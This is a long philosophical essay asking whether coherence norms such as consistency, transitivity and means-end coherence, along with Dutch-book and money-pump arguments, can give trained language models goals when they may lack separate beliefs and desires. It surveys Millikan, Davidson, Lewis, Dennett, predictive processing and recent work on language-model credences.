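# Can coherence norms give AI systems goals when they have no stable beliefs and desires?

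## Beliefs, desires, coherence and trained networks

Coherence norms are requirements that an agent's attitudes or choices fit together. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not violates one of these norms. Philosophers and economists developed them with people in mind, and mostly assumed that a person has beliefs about how things are and desires about how things should be, and acts on the two together. Arguments about advanced AI often assume that an AI system likewise has a goal and a view of the world, and that as a rational agent it must keep the two in line. But a trained neural network may not contain separate beliefs and desires, in which case it is unclear what the norms would apply to.

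### Direction of fit

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's comparison of two uses of a grocery list. Used as a shopping list, it specifies what should go into the bag, so any mismatch is a mistake in what was bought. Used as an inventory, it records what the shopper has bought, so any mismatch is a mistake in the list. Desires resemble the shopping list and beliefs the inventory. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief should match the world and is false if it doesn't, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it, and isn't a mistake just because it is unsatisfied.

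*A State of Besire* (2021) discusses Michael Smith's causal account of the difference between belief and desire. The belief that it is raining tends to disappear when one looks out at a dry street, while the desire that it rain tends to remain. This account has an advantage for studying machines, since researchers can at least try to check which internal states change in response to contrary evidence and which persist.

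Beliefs and desires produce little action on their own. In Millikan's example, a woman wants to keep off the rain and believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, so she goes to the closet. Without the desire she would have no reason to go, and without the belief she might search the car instead. She could also use the same belief for another purpose, such as working out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. This free recombination is central to a belief-desire structure, in which some states represent how things are, others represent what is to be brought about, and the two combine to produce action. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* compares beliefs to a map and desires to a destination. A better map makes it easier to reach a destination but does not provide one.

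The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes two views of how her belief and desire explain her walk to the closet. The dominant view since Donald Davidson is that they caused it. An older view, which owed much to Wittgenstein and Anscombe, held that citing them makes sense of the walk or justifies it without naming a cause. The dispute matters more for machines than for people. On the causal view, one would expect to find states inside the system that cause its behaviour. Interpretationism holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so an interpretationist can decide whether it has them without examining its internals.

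### Four coherence norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes structural rationality, the fit among a person's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which concerns whether she responds properly to her reasons and evidence. A believer in astrology may have perfectly coherent attitudes even though she responds poorly to the evidence.

Consistency rules out sets of beliefs that cannot all be true. A man who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has just overcooked the eggs has to give up at least one of these beliefs. A related norm, additivity, governs credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that either is true should equal the sum of the credences in each. It will certainly either rain today or not, so credences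 in rain and in no rain should add up to 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.41 violate additivity slightly, because they add up to 1.01.

Transitivity is the norm that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Someone with the first two preferences who prefers C to A has circular preferences. Another norm is that people should intend the means to their ends. Someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on their bike now, but doesn't intend to get on the bike, violates this norm.

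These norms rule out combinations of attitudes, and one can usually spot a violation without knowing which attitude is at fault. On a common reading, they also leave open how to repair it. The would-be shopper can get on the bike or give up on the groceries. The encyclopedia's harder case is Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to. Philosophers who read the requirement narrowly hold that, given her belief, rationality requires her to form the intention. Those who read it widely hold that she can restore coherence equally well by dropping the belief. So on the wide reading, coherence norms do not single out one set of goals, however strictly an agent follows them.

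Even for people, some applications of coherence norms are disputed. An author may believe every claim in her book and still write in the preface that it surely contains an error. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but she is arguably being sensible.

### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a simple example. Someone will pay $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains today, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, so she loses $0.10. Her prices correspond to credences of 0.5 and 0.6, which are incoherent because they add up to more than 1.

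The example generalises. According to the Dutch Book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out, if someone's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. A converse theorem holds that if the prices obey the axioms, no such set exists, given suitable limits on the bets. The side that loses may be the bookmaker. If the bookmaker buys the two rain bets from our bettor instead of selling them to her, she collects $1.10 and pays out $1, gaining ten cents. She can also decline to bet. So the theorem shows that incoherent prices expose a bettor to a sure loss, which may never actually occur.

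A money pump is the equivalent for preferences of a Dutch book for credences. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her worse off by her own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how this could happen to a sane person with the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. Where she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. If she starts with one lump, she will swap it for three, swap that for two, and then pay a penny to go back to one, which leaves her with the same coffee and a penny less.

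Looking ahead can prevent this loss, but not for every order of offers. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that accepting the second will lead her to pay at the third, so she takes the three lumps and stops there. But suppose the seller first offers to let her keep the one-lump cup for good if she pays a penny. If she declines, he will offer two lumps for it, and if she declines again, three. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take three lumps over one. At the middle offer she is therefore choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. So at the first offer she is choosing between two lumps and one lump minus a penny, and she pays as long as she prefers one lump to two by more than a penny's worth. She could have kept the cup for free by declining every offer, but her later preferences would have led her to accept one.

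Many philosophers think Dutch books and money pumps reveal that incoherent attitudes are already irrational, and deny that the loss makes them so. The loss is usually hypothetical, and only someone who knows the victim's mind in detail could inflict it. This distinction matters for AI because a system is under no practical pressure from bets that nobody offers it.

### How developers train a language model

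A language model is a neural network whose weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (roughly, the next word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one widely used method, in which people rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores outputs, then adjust the original model's weights towards answers with higher scores.

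Both stages of training score a network only on its outputs. Two networks with identical outputs would therefore get the same score, even if one stored its facts separately from its aims and the other had no such division. Which one emerges would depend on which arrangement the training adjustments reach more easily. This doesn't show that the division is absent. A network that predicts text by people with beliefs and desires might well do better if it models them, and it might even come to organise its own processing in a similar way. But nobody puts that structure there, and a good score is not by itself evidence of it.

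Hofweber and colleagues, who leave desires aside, raise a further doubt about whether base models have beliefs. Even if a base model builds an internal model of the world, a false but simpler world model might predict the training text more efficiently than a true one. Nothing would be wrong with the false model by the standard of base training, whereas a belief is defective simply for being false. They conclude that a base model's representations may not count as beliefs, and that post-training that rewards truthful answers can change this.

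Language agents are programs that wrap a language model in further software, including a written record of what the agent has observed and what it plans to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues for attributing beliefs and desires to such agents, partly because their designers meant these records to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. Nobody designs these roles into a trained network on its own, so researchers have to investigate whether it has states that play them.

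### Three ways the structure may be missing

A single state may function as both a belief and a desire. Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, and her simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call carries the information that food is there and also brings the chicks to it. The chicks don't first form a belief about the food, consult their desire to eat and draw a conclusion. Millikan considers these states more primitive than beliefs and desires, because an animal can use purely descriptive states only if it can already combine them with goals. A network might have a similar state, such as an internal pattern that registers a request for dangerous information and, in the same step, makes a refusal more likely. If the network uses what the pattern registers only for refusing, it has no separate belief and desire that could cohere with each other.

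Smith argued that no state could have both directions of fit, since a state cannot both persist and disappear when the evidence contradicts it. *A State of Besire* presents the attitude of hope as a counterexample. A man may go on hoping for a raise after his boss has said no, when he would no longer believe he was getting one, but he stops hoping once the pay cheque arrives. That seems right about hope, though hope is a sophisticated human attitude, quite unlike the hen's call. A robot in *Direction of Fit* is closer to the case of AI systems. It has an expectation about how a handshake will go, and one parameter sets how much it updates that expectation when it feels the other person's hand. When the parameter is high, the expectation gives way, as a belief would, and the grip is weak. When the parameter is low, the robot forces the handshake to fit the expectation, as though the expectation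 were a desire.

A network might instead have recognisable beliefs and desires at any given moment, but ones that change with the context. The same weights might give cautious advice in one conversation and reckless advice in another. Two people are not irrational just because they disagree, so before calling the model incoherent one has to settle whose attitudes these are: those of the underlying model, of one instance (the model running on a particular conversation), or of a persona it has taken on. How much the attitudes vary is an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each of several hundred cases, asking, for instance, whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict the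 answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. The inferred beliefs also shifted as a model reasoned through a case. The strongest models' beliefs therefore look steadier across framings than a sceptic might expect, at least about yes-or-no facts, but the result does not show whether their desires are equally steady.

The most radical possibility is that a system has no internal states that correspond to beliefs or desires, only a policy, the full rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. Every system that acts has a policy. The usual example of a system with nothing more is a thermostat, which only switches on the cooling when the thermometer reaches a set point. It will never close the blinds against the sun, although people describe it as trying to keep the room comfortable. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* still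 attributes one very narrow desire to it, because the paper attributes desires wherever they help with prediction. Ward (2026) requires more. A state that directs behaviour must help explain how the system reaches an outcome under varying conditions, and its contribution must not be tied to any particular piece of behaviour. If something blocks the usual route to the outcome, the state should be able to drive another one. By that standard, the thermostat appears to have no desire, and goal-like text produced in familiar settings is not enough to show that a network has one.

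### Three questions

The inference from "a rational agent must be coherent" to "an advanced AI will have goals" leaves three separate questions unanswered.

Hofweber and colleagues contrast a person who holds contradictory beliefs with a toaster. The person is irrational because coherence norms apply to her and she violates them, while the toaster is arational because no norm of rationality applies to it. A network that gives conflicting answers could be either irrational or arational, so the conflict alone doesn't show whether coherence norms apply to it.

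Satisfying the norms may not be enough to have goals. A balance scale tips towards the heavier of two parcels. Its "choices" are transitive and nobody could run a money pump on it, yet few people would say that it wants weight. Representation theorems are proofs that choices meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising some utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes that ranks them and measures how much better one is than another), and the scale's choices can be described this way too. At a minimum, a goal is an outcome or standard that a system's behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change, but what else a goal requires is disputed.

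Arguments about what rationality requires can't show whether pressure to satisfy the norms would cause goals to form. That takes evidence about what training does to networks. Suppose a trading program keeps losing money by going round in a circle of trades, and its developers retrain it until the losses stop. The program might now contain a stable ranking of outcomes that guides everything it does, or it might only have learned to refuse one of the trades. Either change would stop the losses. Having goals doesn't require coherence either, since the coffee drinker plainly has goals even though her preferences are cyclic.

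## Whether coherence norms apply to a system without separate beliefs and desires

Philosophers state coherence norms as requirements on attitudes such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. A system with no attitudes has nothing for these norms to apply to, so it seems to be arational, as a toaster surely is. But a network could have beliefs without desires, or single states that work as both. Some coherence norms concern only one kind of attitude, so they could apply to a network that has only beliefs.

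### Why a toaster never breaks the norms

Akrasia is the failure to intend what one believes one ought to do. On the narrow reading, the norm against akrasia applies only when someone believes she ought to do something, and it requires her to intend to do it. A toaster has no such belief, so the norm never applies to it. On the wide reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, rationality prohibits the combination of having the belief and lacking the intention. A toaster never has the belief, so it always complies. The wide reading therefore needs a further condition on which systems the prohibition governs.

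Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that attitudes are not coherent merely because none of them clash, since a random collection of unrelated attitudes doesn't clash either. Likewise, a network that never contradicts itself is not necessarily coherent. Its internal states may fit together, or it may have no states that could clash.

A network may also be arational with respect to some norms but not others. Suppose a network has beliefs, including beliefs about what it ought to do, but cannot form intentions. On the narrow reading of the norm against akrasia, it violates the norm with every such belief. On the wide reading, it can comply, but only by never believing that it ought to do anything. Neither result is attractive, so it seems better to say that the norm against akrasia does not apply to this network, while the norm against contradictory beliefs does.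 Daoust (2023), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, counts at least 25 such requirements proposed in print and argues that nobody has yet found a feature that unites them, so we may have to ask about each one separately.

### Whether coherence has any authority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that coherence as such has authority even over people. Daoust reports two of his objections. First, people can satisfy every structural requirement while being entirely wrong or unreasonable. Second, coherence doesn't seem to guide anyone's thinking. For example, a woman deciding whether to believe that it will rain looks at the forecast rather than asking whether the belief would match her other beliefs.

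Kolodny explains the appearance of a special fault differently. If someone believes both that it will rain and that it won't, her evidence cannot adequately support both beliefs, so at least one of them is a poor response to it. On his view, this is her only fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts the requirements of consistency of belief and means-end coherence but accepts those against akrasia.

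Critics reply with cases in which each attitude is fine by itself but the combination looks irrational. In the encyclopedia's example, a man has good evidence that he must get on his bike to reach the supermarket. His reasons permit him to go but don't require it, so they also permit him not to get on the bike. He could then intend to go, believe that he must get on the bike, and not intend to get on it, without any one of these going against his reasons.

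Alex Worsnip, a co-author of the encyclopedia's entry, defends the authority of coherence by appealing to how people frame decisions. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Fitting Things Together*, nobody decides whether to believe something and then considers separately whether to believe its negation. Likewise, someone who knows that a means is necessary weighs intending both the end and the means against intending neither. On his account, the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is a reason to rule it out from the start. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) suggests an intermediate position, on which coherence requirements may have no authority in isolation but matter as part of a wider set of norms.

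These views differ on which machines coherence norms apply to. Worsnip's reasons concern how to structure deliberation, so they don't apply to a system that never weighs options. Kolodny would look at how a system responds to evidence, and a network that contradicts itself would be at fault only if it has attitudes that ought to respond to evidence. Neither view implies that an incoherent system will tend to become coherent.

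### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues begin by distinguishing two senses of "rational". In the sense they call deflationary, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the representational sense, to call a system rational is to evaluate the internal states that produce its behaviour, as when we say that a person acted on a reasonable belief. A system that did its job very well through a mechanism that represents nothing about the world would be rational in the deflationary sense and arational in the representational one. They use the representational sense because the question becomes trivial in the deflationary one.

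They grant for the sake of argument that a language model's internal states represent the world, but carrying information is not enough for belief, and even representing the world may not be. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about animals. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If a man imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with his imagining just because it is false, but if he believes it, the belief is defective for that reason alone, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

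A base model's states, by contrast, only have to help predict the next token. Its training text comes from many people who disagree with one another. A model that captures those disagreements has learned its data well, so requiring it to be coherent would go against what it is trained to do. People, however, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models are generally arational.

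A model's states might acquire truth as a standard in three ways. Post-training can reward truthful answers. A camera or other sensor can make the states responsive to what is in front of it, provided the connection works somewhat as perception does in people. Or developers can select the original training text for its truth. This selection has to be deliberate, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do, and text that merely happens to be true would not change that. Once truth is the standard, a requirement of consistency follows, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true and so at least one of them is defective.

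This argument concerns beliefs held at the same time. Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for changing beliefs in response to evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. If developers edit a model's weights to correct a false belief, the model hasn't reasoned its way to the new belief, but its beliefs should still be consistent afterward. Their view of evidence dates from 2024 and seems less convincing for agents that run searches and tests and read the results as they work.

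### Degrees of belief from yes and no

To apply additivity to a language model, one first needs to know what its credences are. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the probability that a word comes next is not a degree of belief in a claim. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. Let as(p) be the total probability that the model gives to all the ways of assenting, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(p) be the total for all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in p is then

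cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the total probability of assent and dissent excludes replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. Suppose p is the claim that the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and a model gives 0.56 to assent, 0.24 to dissent and 0.20 to other replies. Its credence in p is 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.70. If it gives 0.40 to assent and 0.40 to dissent when asked whether the Nile is *not* longer, its credence in that claim is 0.50. The two credences sum to 1.20, which violates additivity.

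Hofweber and colleagues' definition deliberately allows a model's dissent from a claim to differ from its assent to the claim's negation. If they had stipulated that the two were the same, this kind of incoherence would be impossible by definition. They hold that a rational model ought to make the two match, and whether real models do so is an empirical question. They also leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure that", because a model's stated confidence may not match its credence, and a mismatch is arguably a further kind of incoherence.

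The Dutch book argument that credences should add up to 1 depends on bets, which a language model may never be offered. Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on an argument from accuracy, whose central result the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results, so lower scores are better. The model's credences of 0.70 and 0.50 score 0.30² + 0.50² = 0.34 if the Nile is longer and 0.70² + 0.50² = 0.74 if it isn't. Credences of 0.60 and 0.40 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they would be more accurate whichever river is longer. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. A thinker who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend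 on betting.

The formula derives a model's beliefs from its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

### From rated truthful to aiming at truth

Both the consistency norm and the accuracy argument depend on the claim that post-training can make a model's states aim at truth. But raters reward what they believe to be true, so the states may aim at what raters believe instead. Hofweber and colleagues raise this doubt themselves and leave it open. They note that a similar doubt applies to human perception, which may connect people only with how things appear.

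Suppose most raters believe that the colour red enrages bulls, when in fact bulls respond to the movement of the cape. A model then scores better by agreeing with the raters. If the function of an internal state is whatever training selected it for, the state behind that answer is false but not defective. Raters also disagree with one another, so a model that learns to satisfy each kind of rater might give contradictory answers and still be doing what the ratings rewarded. This is the same argument as the one for calling base models arational, with raters in place of the people who wrote the training text.

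If truth is the standard because developers and raters mean to reward it, then the standard comes from the developers' purpose and could be there even where training has produced something else. The parallel with perception is limited. Someone who misjudges the height of a step trips, whatever other people believe about the step, but a model that only receives ratings gets no such correction. Some training comes closer, because a program runs the model's code or checks its arithmetic and the reward depends on whether the answer works. This covers only questions that a program can check.

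Ratings also apply to the text a model writes rather than to the states behind it. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the two are properly connected. But a model might represent a fact accurately while a separate process picks the answer raters like. The accurate representation would then be a better candidate for a belief than anything the answers reveal, and the credence formula would not capture it.

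Even a genuine standard of truth may not be enough for coherence norms to apply. Editors compile an encyclopedia to be accurate, so an entry that gives the wrong capital for a country is defective. If two entries contradict each other, at least one needs correcting, but nobody concludes that the encyclopedia is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues can agree, because they present the standard of truth as a minimal requirement for belief and deny that a dictionary knows anything. Something else must then separate a believer from a reference book, and a natural candidate is that a believer combines her beliefs with her desires to decide what to do. If that is the difference, a complete case for applying coherence norms to a model's beliefs must also address its desires.

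### A standard for desire

Hofweber and colleagues say that desires and intentions can also be open to rational evaluation, but set them aside as more complex cases. To extend their argument to desires, one would need a standard of correctness for desire that plays the role truth plays for belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views on which attitudes are incoherent when they can't all succeed. A belief might succeed by being true, and an intention or preference by being satisfied. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, defend a general account of this kind, on which, roughly, a set of attitudes is coherent if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at once.

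This works well for intentions. A man who intends to spend Saturday in Oslo and also intends to spend it in Lima cannot do both, so he has to give up one of those intentions. But conflicting desires need not be irrational. He may want to attend a wedding in each city that day, choose one and go on wishing he could be at the other, even though one of these desires is certain to go unsatisfied.

One could instead judge a trained network's desire-like states by reward, but this standard would not require them to be coherent. A state would be correct if it led to outputs that score well. If a network reliably keeps its answers short when raters prefer long ones, the state responsible is incorrect by this standard but not incoherent. Correct states would not always fit together either. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true because the world is consistent, but raters can reward caution in one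 conversation and boldness in another, and a network that acquired both tendencies would have two correct states that conflict.

A different proposal is that a desire is correct if its object is good. Ordinary judgement gives this some support. According to the encyclopedia, for example, it may be irrational to hope for something one believes to be bad. But that example involves a belief about what is good, so it doesn't support the proposal for a system that has only desires. Applying the proposal to a network would also require a further argument that goodness is the standard of correctness for its desires, as truth is for its beliefs.

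So the argument from truth does not apply to desires, although a similar argument works for intentions. If a post-trained model has beliefs, there is a fair case that they should be consistent, but that case does not bear on whether the model should want one thing consistently.

### Norms on choices and plans

One way to apply coherence norms to a system without separate beliefs and desires is to use norms that mention only one of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists contradictory intentions and circular preferences as plausible examples of incoherence, and neither involves a belief. Norms can also be stated for choices alone. A policy that picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea violates transitivity, whatever mental states, if any, produce those choices.

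A norm on choices can even cover exploitation. Suppose the policy trades its way round the circle, pays a penny at one step and ends up with tea again. If it would pick tea and a penny over tea alone in a direct choice, it has done worse by the standard of its own choices, and we can say so without finding a desire inside it. The same is true if it buys both rain bets, although the purchases don't show whether the fault lies in the system's credences or in a tendency to buy any bet it is offered.

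Means-end coherence is harder to state without referring to beliefs. A man who intends to shop but stays at home is incoherent only if he believes that shopping requires going out, and he might instead think that he has ordered a delivery. One could require his plan to include whatever steps are in fact necessary, but that would be a different norm. Someone who doesn't know that the shop has moved would violate it, although she is ignorant rather than incoherent. A norm on plans alone can still rule out a schedule that puts one van in two towns at noon, because the conflict is within the plan itself.

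Norms on choices also apply too widely. A program that referees rock-paper-scissors picks paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors. Its choices are cyclic, and every one of them is correct. We can call cyclic choices a failing only if we know that they express a preference or that the system is supposed to rank things, and the choices alone don't establish either. At most, the choices support a criticism in the deflationary sense, that the system isn't doing its job.

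### States that both describe and direct

The other way is to accept that a system has mixed states and ask whether those can clash. Millikan's hen gives a call that indicates food and also brings the chicks. One can extend the test of joint fit to such a state, which fits the world fully if the food is there and the chicks come. If the hen gives a food call and an alarm call together, what they indicate could both be true, since there may well be both food and a hawk, but the chicks can't both come and run for cover. Two patterns in a network could clash both in what they indicate and in what they bring about. One might indicate that the user is a small child and make simple wording more likely, while the other indicates that the user is a practising surgeon and makes technical wording more likely.

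So mixed states can be incoherent, but repairing them differs from repairing contradictory beliefs. A person with contradictory beliefs can give one up and keep all her desires, but a mixed state has to be kept or given up as a whole, so changing what it registers also changes what it does.

Norms that link one kind of attitude to another are harder to apply. A system made up entirely of states like the hen's call never registers a situation without acting on it, so it can't be akratic. Philosophers discuss a human version called a "besire", a single attitude that is both a belief and a desire. The usual example is a moral judgement that moves a person to act without a separate desire. If all her judgements about what she ought to do were like that, she could not make one and remain unmoved by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a genuine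 requirement must be possible to violate. If they are right, the norm against being unmoved would not apply to her, and she would get no credit for complying with it. Means-end coherence doesn't apply to the hen's call either, because the call contains no end that the hen could pursue by other means. This seriously weakens any argument from coherence to goals, because means-end coherence is the norm that most directly connects an agent's view of the world to what it is trying to bring about.

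### Whether predictions could replace desires

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that the human brain uses one kind of state rather than separate beliefs and desires. On predictive-processing theories, higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the lower levels send back the error in the prediction. The brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true, which is action. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry and so expects itself to press. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, by Yon, Heyes and Press, quotes three proponents who see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

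Yon and colleagues object with the case of someone reaching for a mug. According to the theory, she reaches because her brain predicts that her hand is already at the mug, and her reflexes make this come true. But her senses register that her hand is still by her side. For the prediction to last long enough to move her arm, her brain has to give it a high weight (theorists call this precision) and give the sensory evidence a low one. This trade-off is zero-sum, as it was for the robot's handshake, so a prediction that is working as a desire can't also respond to evidence as a belief would. Yet people do both at once. If something disturbs her reach, she can sense the disturbance and correct her movement while it is under way. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they argue that at least one level must.

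The case is also a problem for the norm of consistency. If the prediction that her hand is at the mug counts as a belief, it conflicts with what her senses register at the start of every reach. A norm against that conflict would forbid her to move. Someone who holds that there are only predictions would need a different norm, perhaps that mismatches should shrink over time. That norm could still rule out a prediction that neither changes in response to evidence nor produces any movement. It could also rule out two equally firm predictions that place the same hand on the mug and on the telephone at the same time.

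A theory that replaces beliefs and desires with predictions could not explain what is wrong with wishful thinking. Suppose a man who wants his test results to be good comes to expect that they are, and avoids opening the letter. If beliefs and desires are separate, we can criticize him for letting what he wants settle what he believes. If there are only predictions, he is holding one firmly and keeping out contrary evidence, which is also how the theory explains an ordinary action like reaching for a mug. The weights given to the prediction and the evidence explain which gives way, but not which should.

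Yon and colleagues' clinical examples support the same conclusion. People with drug addictions can expect a substance to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. The predictions "I will take it" and "I won't enjoy it" are consistent with each other, so the conflict such a person experiences appears only when one of the two states is a desire.

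One development of the theory may bring back the distinction between beliefs and desires. In what theorists call deep temporal models, a system has some predictions about the state of the world and others about actions it could plausibly perform, and it acts to reduce the errors it expects in future. Yon and colleagues say it is tempting to identify these predictions with beliefs and desires, though the theorists themselves have not done so. If the predictions are beliefs and desires, the norms that link the two would apply again, even though both kinds of prediction serve to reduce error. A base model also learns only from prediction error, but that doesn't show that all its states are of one kind. If only some parts of a network have this division, means-end coherence might apply only to what those parts do.

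## Whether a coherent interpretation is enough for having goals

In the discussion so far, a system first has beliefs and desires, and a norm then requires them to fit together. Interpretationists reverse this order, holding that a creature has beliefs and desires because its behaviour makes sense as that of someone whose attitudes mostly fit together. If they are right, a network could have goals even if nobody ever finds separate beliefs and desires inside it.

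### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. The interpreter can tell that Kurt thinks the sentence is true, but whether he thinks so depends on both what the words mean and what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson proposes that she assume Kurt is mostly right and mostly consistent by her own standards, and work out the meanings from there. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thinks the interpreter has no choice but to follow it, because if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely consistent and true, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all.

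In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson compares attributing attitudes to measuring length. Measuring length presupposes that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would suspect our measurements or doubt that the rods had definite lengths. Davidson thinks transitivity plays much the same role for preferences, and he doubts that anything could clearly convince us that someone's preferences were circular at a single moment. The coffee drinker with the sugar lumps seems to be a counterexample, though we understand her circular preferences only because her reasons for each of them make sense. Davidson's claim is therefore more plausible about the whole pattern of someone's attitudes than about any three preferences.

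David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) asks what makes it true that a man called Karl has certain beliefs and desires, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis answers that the correct interpretation should satisfy a set of constraints as well as possible. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be roughly those that someone with his evidence and upbringing ought to have. If Karl carries an umbrella, we could interpret this as rational by saying that he wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas attract rain, but nothing in his life would explain that belief. So coherence between Karl's attitudes and his actions doesn't settle what he wants. Formal results about rival interpretations make this problem more precise.

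Daniel Dennett calls one way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagines a contest between a person and a Martian who predicts everything from physics. They watch a woman answer the phone and ask her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to pick up a bottle of wine. The person immediately predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the movements of a vast number of particles, so the person's quick success looks miraculous to him. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern in human behaviour.

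In *The Real Myth of Coherence*, Wooram Lee similarly thinks that the requirements of coherence are descriptions of how activated beliefs and intentions operate, not norms. An activated attitude is, roughly, one at work in someone's thinking rather than lying in memory. If the would-be shopper has her plan and the need for the bike clearly in mind, and still says that she does not intend to get on it, her listeners will doubt that she intends to go shopping. Lee could also answer an apparent counterexample, the author who writes in her preface that her book must contain an error and whom we still understand. She can't think about several hundred claims at once, so her conflicting beliefs are never all active together. If the book made only three claims, her preface would start to sound confused.

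### Interpreting a language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to solve a puzzle about names. Unlike a photocopier, which only passes on words that already refer to something, a language model can make up a name for a new thing. If the model has intentions, as an interpretationist may say it does, it can give the name its reference as a person would.

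Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), make the interpretationist criterion more exact with three tests: accuracy, power and tractability. Roughly, attributing beliefs and desires should yield predictions that are correct, cover a lot of behaviour, and are practical to work out. For example, if we suppose that a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) wants a failing test to pass, we can predict that it will read the error message, change the relevant file, and try something else if the test fails again. The same supposition works across thousands of projects and requires no knowledge of the model's weights. The three tests can conflict. "It wants to be helpful" covers almost every conversation but predicts few particular actions, while "it wants to end this answer with a question" predicts one action and nothing else.

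Developers can often predict what a network will do by running a copy of it on the same input, which isn't possible with people. This method is accurate, covers all of the network's behavior and takes little effort. If a system had beliefs and desires only when attributing them was the best way to predict what it does, no network would have any. An interpretationist can reply that running a copy gives one prediction at a time and doesn't show what the cases have in common. The supposition about the coding agent does show this, because we can use it to predict that very different actions will lead to the same result.

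We also have to specify which entity the criterion applies to. In *Claude's Right to Die?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) attribute coherent beliefs and desires to instances of the model rather than to the model itself, partly because one instance can act like a research assistant while another acts like a political zealot.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the everyday observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They argue that anything that answers questions acts, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. They argue in a similar way from reliable answers to knowledge, and from knowledge to belief. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They remain neutral on whether having intentions is part of what it is to act, and claim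 only that it is reasonable to infer intentions from actions.

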